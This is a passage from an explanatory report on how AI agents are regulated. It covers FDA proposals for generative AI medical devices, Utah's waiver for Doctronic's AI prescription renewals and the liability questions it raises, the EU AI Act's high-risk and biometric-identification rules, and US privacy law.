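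According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA is considering testing such devices roughly as medical schools and licensing bodies test clinicians. Developers would first use benchmarks to show that a device has clinical knowledge and behaves safely, with extra tests for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. They would then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of a sample of cases. Small samples usually miss rare, dangerous errors, so accepting more uncertainty would be safer for decisions about acne cream than for decisions about blood thinners.

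The paper does not commit the FDA to any approach (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the framework to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

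### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah calls its waivers regulatory mitigation agreements. The one between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic covers three sets of rules:

- The division will not act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions through software that has no professional licence.
- It will not enforce certain telehealth rules. It accepts Doctronic's chatbot interview and escalation process in place of the usual duties to take a history and refer patients.
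- It will not discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. This protection does not cover a clinician who deals directly with the patient or another provider.

A renewal can therefore carry the name of a licensed person who made no decision about it. If someone accused Doctronic of dispensing drugs without a licensed prescriber, the company could cite that name, but a court might look at who actually made the decision.

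In return, Doctronic must follow the approved drug list and procedures, tell patients that they are dealing with AI, protect their data and report to the state every month. It may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising. If Doctronic breaks the terms and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement ends and the division can enforce the law as usual. Either the Office or Doctronic can also end the agreement at any time without giving a reason. The first 12 months, counted from the last signature, run to 24 October 2026.

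The waiver binds only Utah's licensing division, so it protects Doctronic from punishment under the state's licensing rules but not from action by the FDA. Doctronic must still follow federal law and obtain any federal permission it needs. Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have.

### The case for and against such trials

Supporters argue that a limited trial lets a state learn before it changes the law permanently. The Utah Department of Commerce makes this argument for a second agreement, with Legion Health. That agreement covers psychiatric prescriptions in a state where up to 500,000 people lack adequate mental health care. Michelle Mello, the Stanford health-law professor, has criticised parts of the Doctronic pilot but wrote that it "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine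 with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Banning the pilot would also leave some patients waiting for medicines they already take.

Opponents object partly to who runs the Utah programme. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argues that a commerce department told to encourage AI has different incentives from a regulator whose main task is patient safety. KSL.com reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the programme. Eleven of the 14 members of the medical licensing board signed the letter asking for the programme's suspension, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Steinbrook, of the consumer group Public Citizen, wants medical boards to make such decisions. Doctors' safety concerns may be valid even if they have a financial interest in keeping renewals to themselves.

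Mello also points out that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check for other problems. An agent could renew every drug correctly and still cause some patients to miss a blood pressure check or cancer screening. A trial that measures only agreement on renewals would not detect the missed checks, which weakens the claim that the trial will produce the evidence lawmakers need.

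### Who could be sued over one wrong renewal?

Suppose that Doctronic's pilot has reached its third phase. A man who takes a blood thinner tells the chatbot that he has started a new painkiller. The system should send his case to a physician but renews the drug, and he has a serious bleed. He could sue several parties:

| Possible defendant | Main argument against it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
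| The named clinician | She let her name appear on a prescription without checking it | She never saw the case and followed an approved procedure |
| Doctronic | It designed and ran a system that missed a warning sign | Its terms of service disclaim liability, or the drug did not cause the bleed |
| The model's supplier | Its model failed to recognise a dangerous combination | It sold a general model, and Doctronic decided how to use it |
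| A hospital | It chose the agent or set its permissions | None needed here, because no hospital took part |

A hospital would be a more likely defendant in the antibiotic example, because it would have bought the agent and decided whether orders needed a signature. In either case, the patient would also have to show that a careful prescriber would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the injury.

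Having a doctor involved affects claims against the developer. Under the American learned intermediary doctrine, a drug or device maker can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing clinician. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that the doctrine may still protect a developer whose software advises doctors, although scholars question how well doctors can judge a system whose reasoning they can't see. If no clinician considers a prescription renewal, the reason for the doctrine largely disappears, and a claim against the developer should become easier to make.

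Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports Mello's criticism that accountability remains unclear because Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability. These terms are separate from the state's agreement, which preserves patients' right to seek a remedy. A court would have to decide whether the disclaimer is valid. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a similar waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign, but that ruling does not bind Utah courts.

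Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its AI, which Becker's Hospital Review says holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Insurance makes money more likely to be available, but it doesn't determine who is legally at fault. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not resolved the question, mostly because nobody has asked them to. In January 2026, families settled five lawsuits that linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), but settlements set no precedent.

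Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is reasonable for faults in the model, but less so when a hospital removes an approval step or connects the agent to an out-of-date guideline. Each party would have more reason to be careful if it were liable for what it controlled.

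Stricter federal regulation may not help injured patients sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Devices that enter the market by easier routes usually remain open to such claims. In *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite problem: each state regulating medical AI differently, as states did with devices before 1976.

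### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include any AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires this for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The antibiotic agent would therefore probably be high-risk even if a doctor signed every order, whereas in the United States the doctor's review could mean that device law doesn't apply.

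The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes |
| Deciding which emergency calls get police or an ambulance first | Yes |
| Identifying people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data | Yes, where the law allows it at all |
| Monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour | Yes |
| Finding a green coat in a shop's footage | Probably not |
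| Detecting rubbish outside the bins | No |

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Prompt injection is an input of this kind, although the article does not name it. The article does not set a maximum error rate or attack success rate, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend heavily on technical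 standards and on how regulators apply the requirement.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Existing device law still applies to clinical agents in the meantime.

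The European Commission has also proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Some of these duties, as now written, might therefore never apply to clinical agents. The reform would also create regulatory sandboxes for new devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes these as temporary, officially supervised tests that are unsuitable for authorising technology on a large scale. The same limit applies to Utah's pilots if the state uses them as a step towards general approval.

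### Police, cameras and biometric data

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except in three situations. Remote biometric identification typically means comparing people's faces or other physical features with a database, at a distance and without their active involvement. Police may use it in real time only when strictly necessary to:

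- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

National law must also permit the use, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start without it, but must request approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output.

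The rules for recorded footage are looser. Police searching it for a particular suspect need approval within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification based on facts directly linked to the crime. This requirement is one of the high-risk rules that now take effect in December 2027, but other EU and national law already limits such searches.

A video agent can avoid many of these restrictions by searching for clothes instead of faces. A search for a woman in a green coat compares her with a description rather than a biometric database, so it is probably not biometric identification under the Act. The search could still reveal her route. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, applies to private operators' footage of identifiable people, with or without biometrics. An operator needs a legal basis for the recording and must assess the privacy risks before monitoring a public area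 on a large scale.

The United States has no equivalent national privacy law, so protection varies by state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, one of the strongest biometric laws, requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue over violations. But it excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour, so written captions of a person's appearance would generally fall outside it.

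### Why medicine has more rules

| | Clinical agents | Private video analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | Licensed professionals, unless a state waives the rule | Usually no licence for the analysis itself |
| Checks before sale | Device law, if it applies | Usually none in the US; the AI Act's high-risk rules for some uses in the EU |
| Reporting harm | Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries | No general duty in the US to report false or missed alerts |
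| Main protection for people affected | Malpractice, product liability and privacy law | Privacy law, plus ordinary negligence claims |

The difference is smaller in practice for Doctronic. Utah has waived the licensing rules, the FDA has not applied device law, and the duty to report harm to the state comes from a contract that either side can end. The Insider reports that Texas and Wyoming offer waivers similar to Utah's, and that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho are preparing bills to license medical AI services.

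Holland & Knight report that some states, by contrast, now restrict chatbots that offer therapy or use professional titles, and that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint in May, the first of its kind. A medical board can bring such a case because the law already defines who may practise medicine, but no comparable board could act against a company whose camera software wrongly reports that a pupil has a gun.
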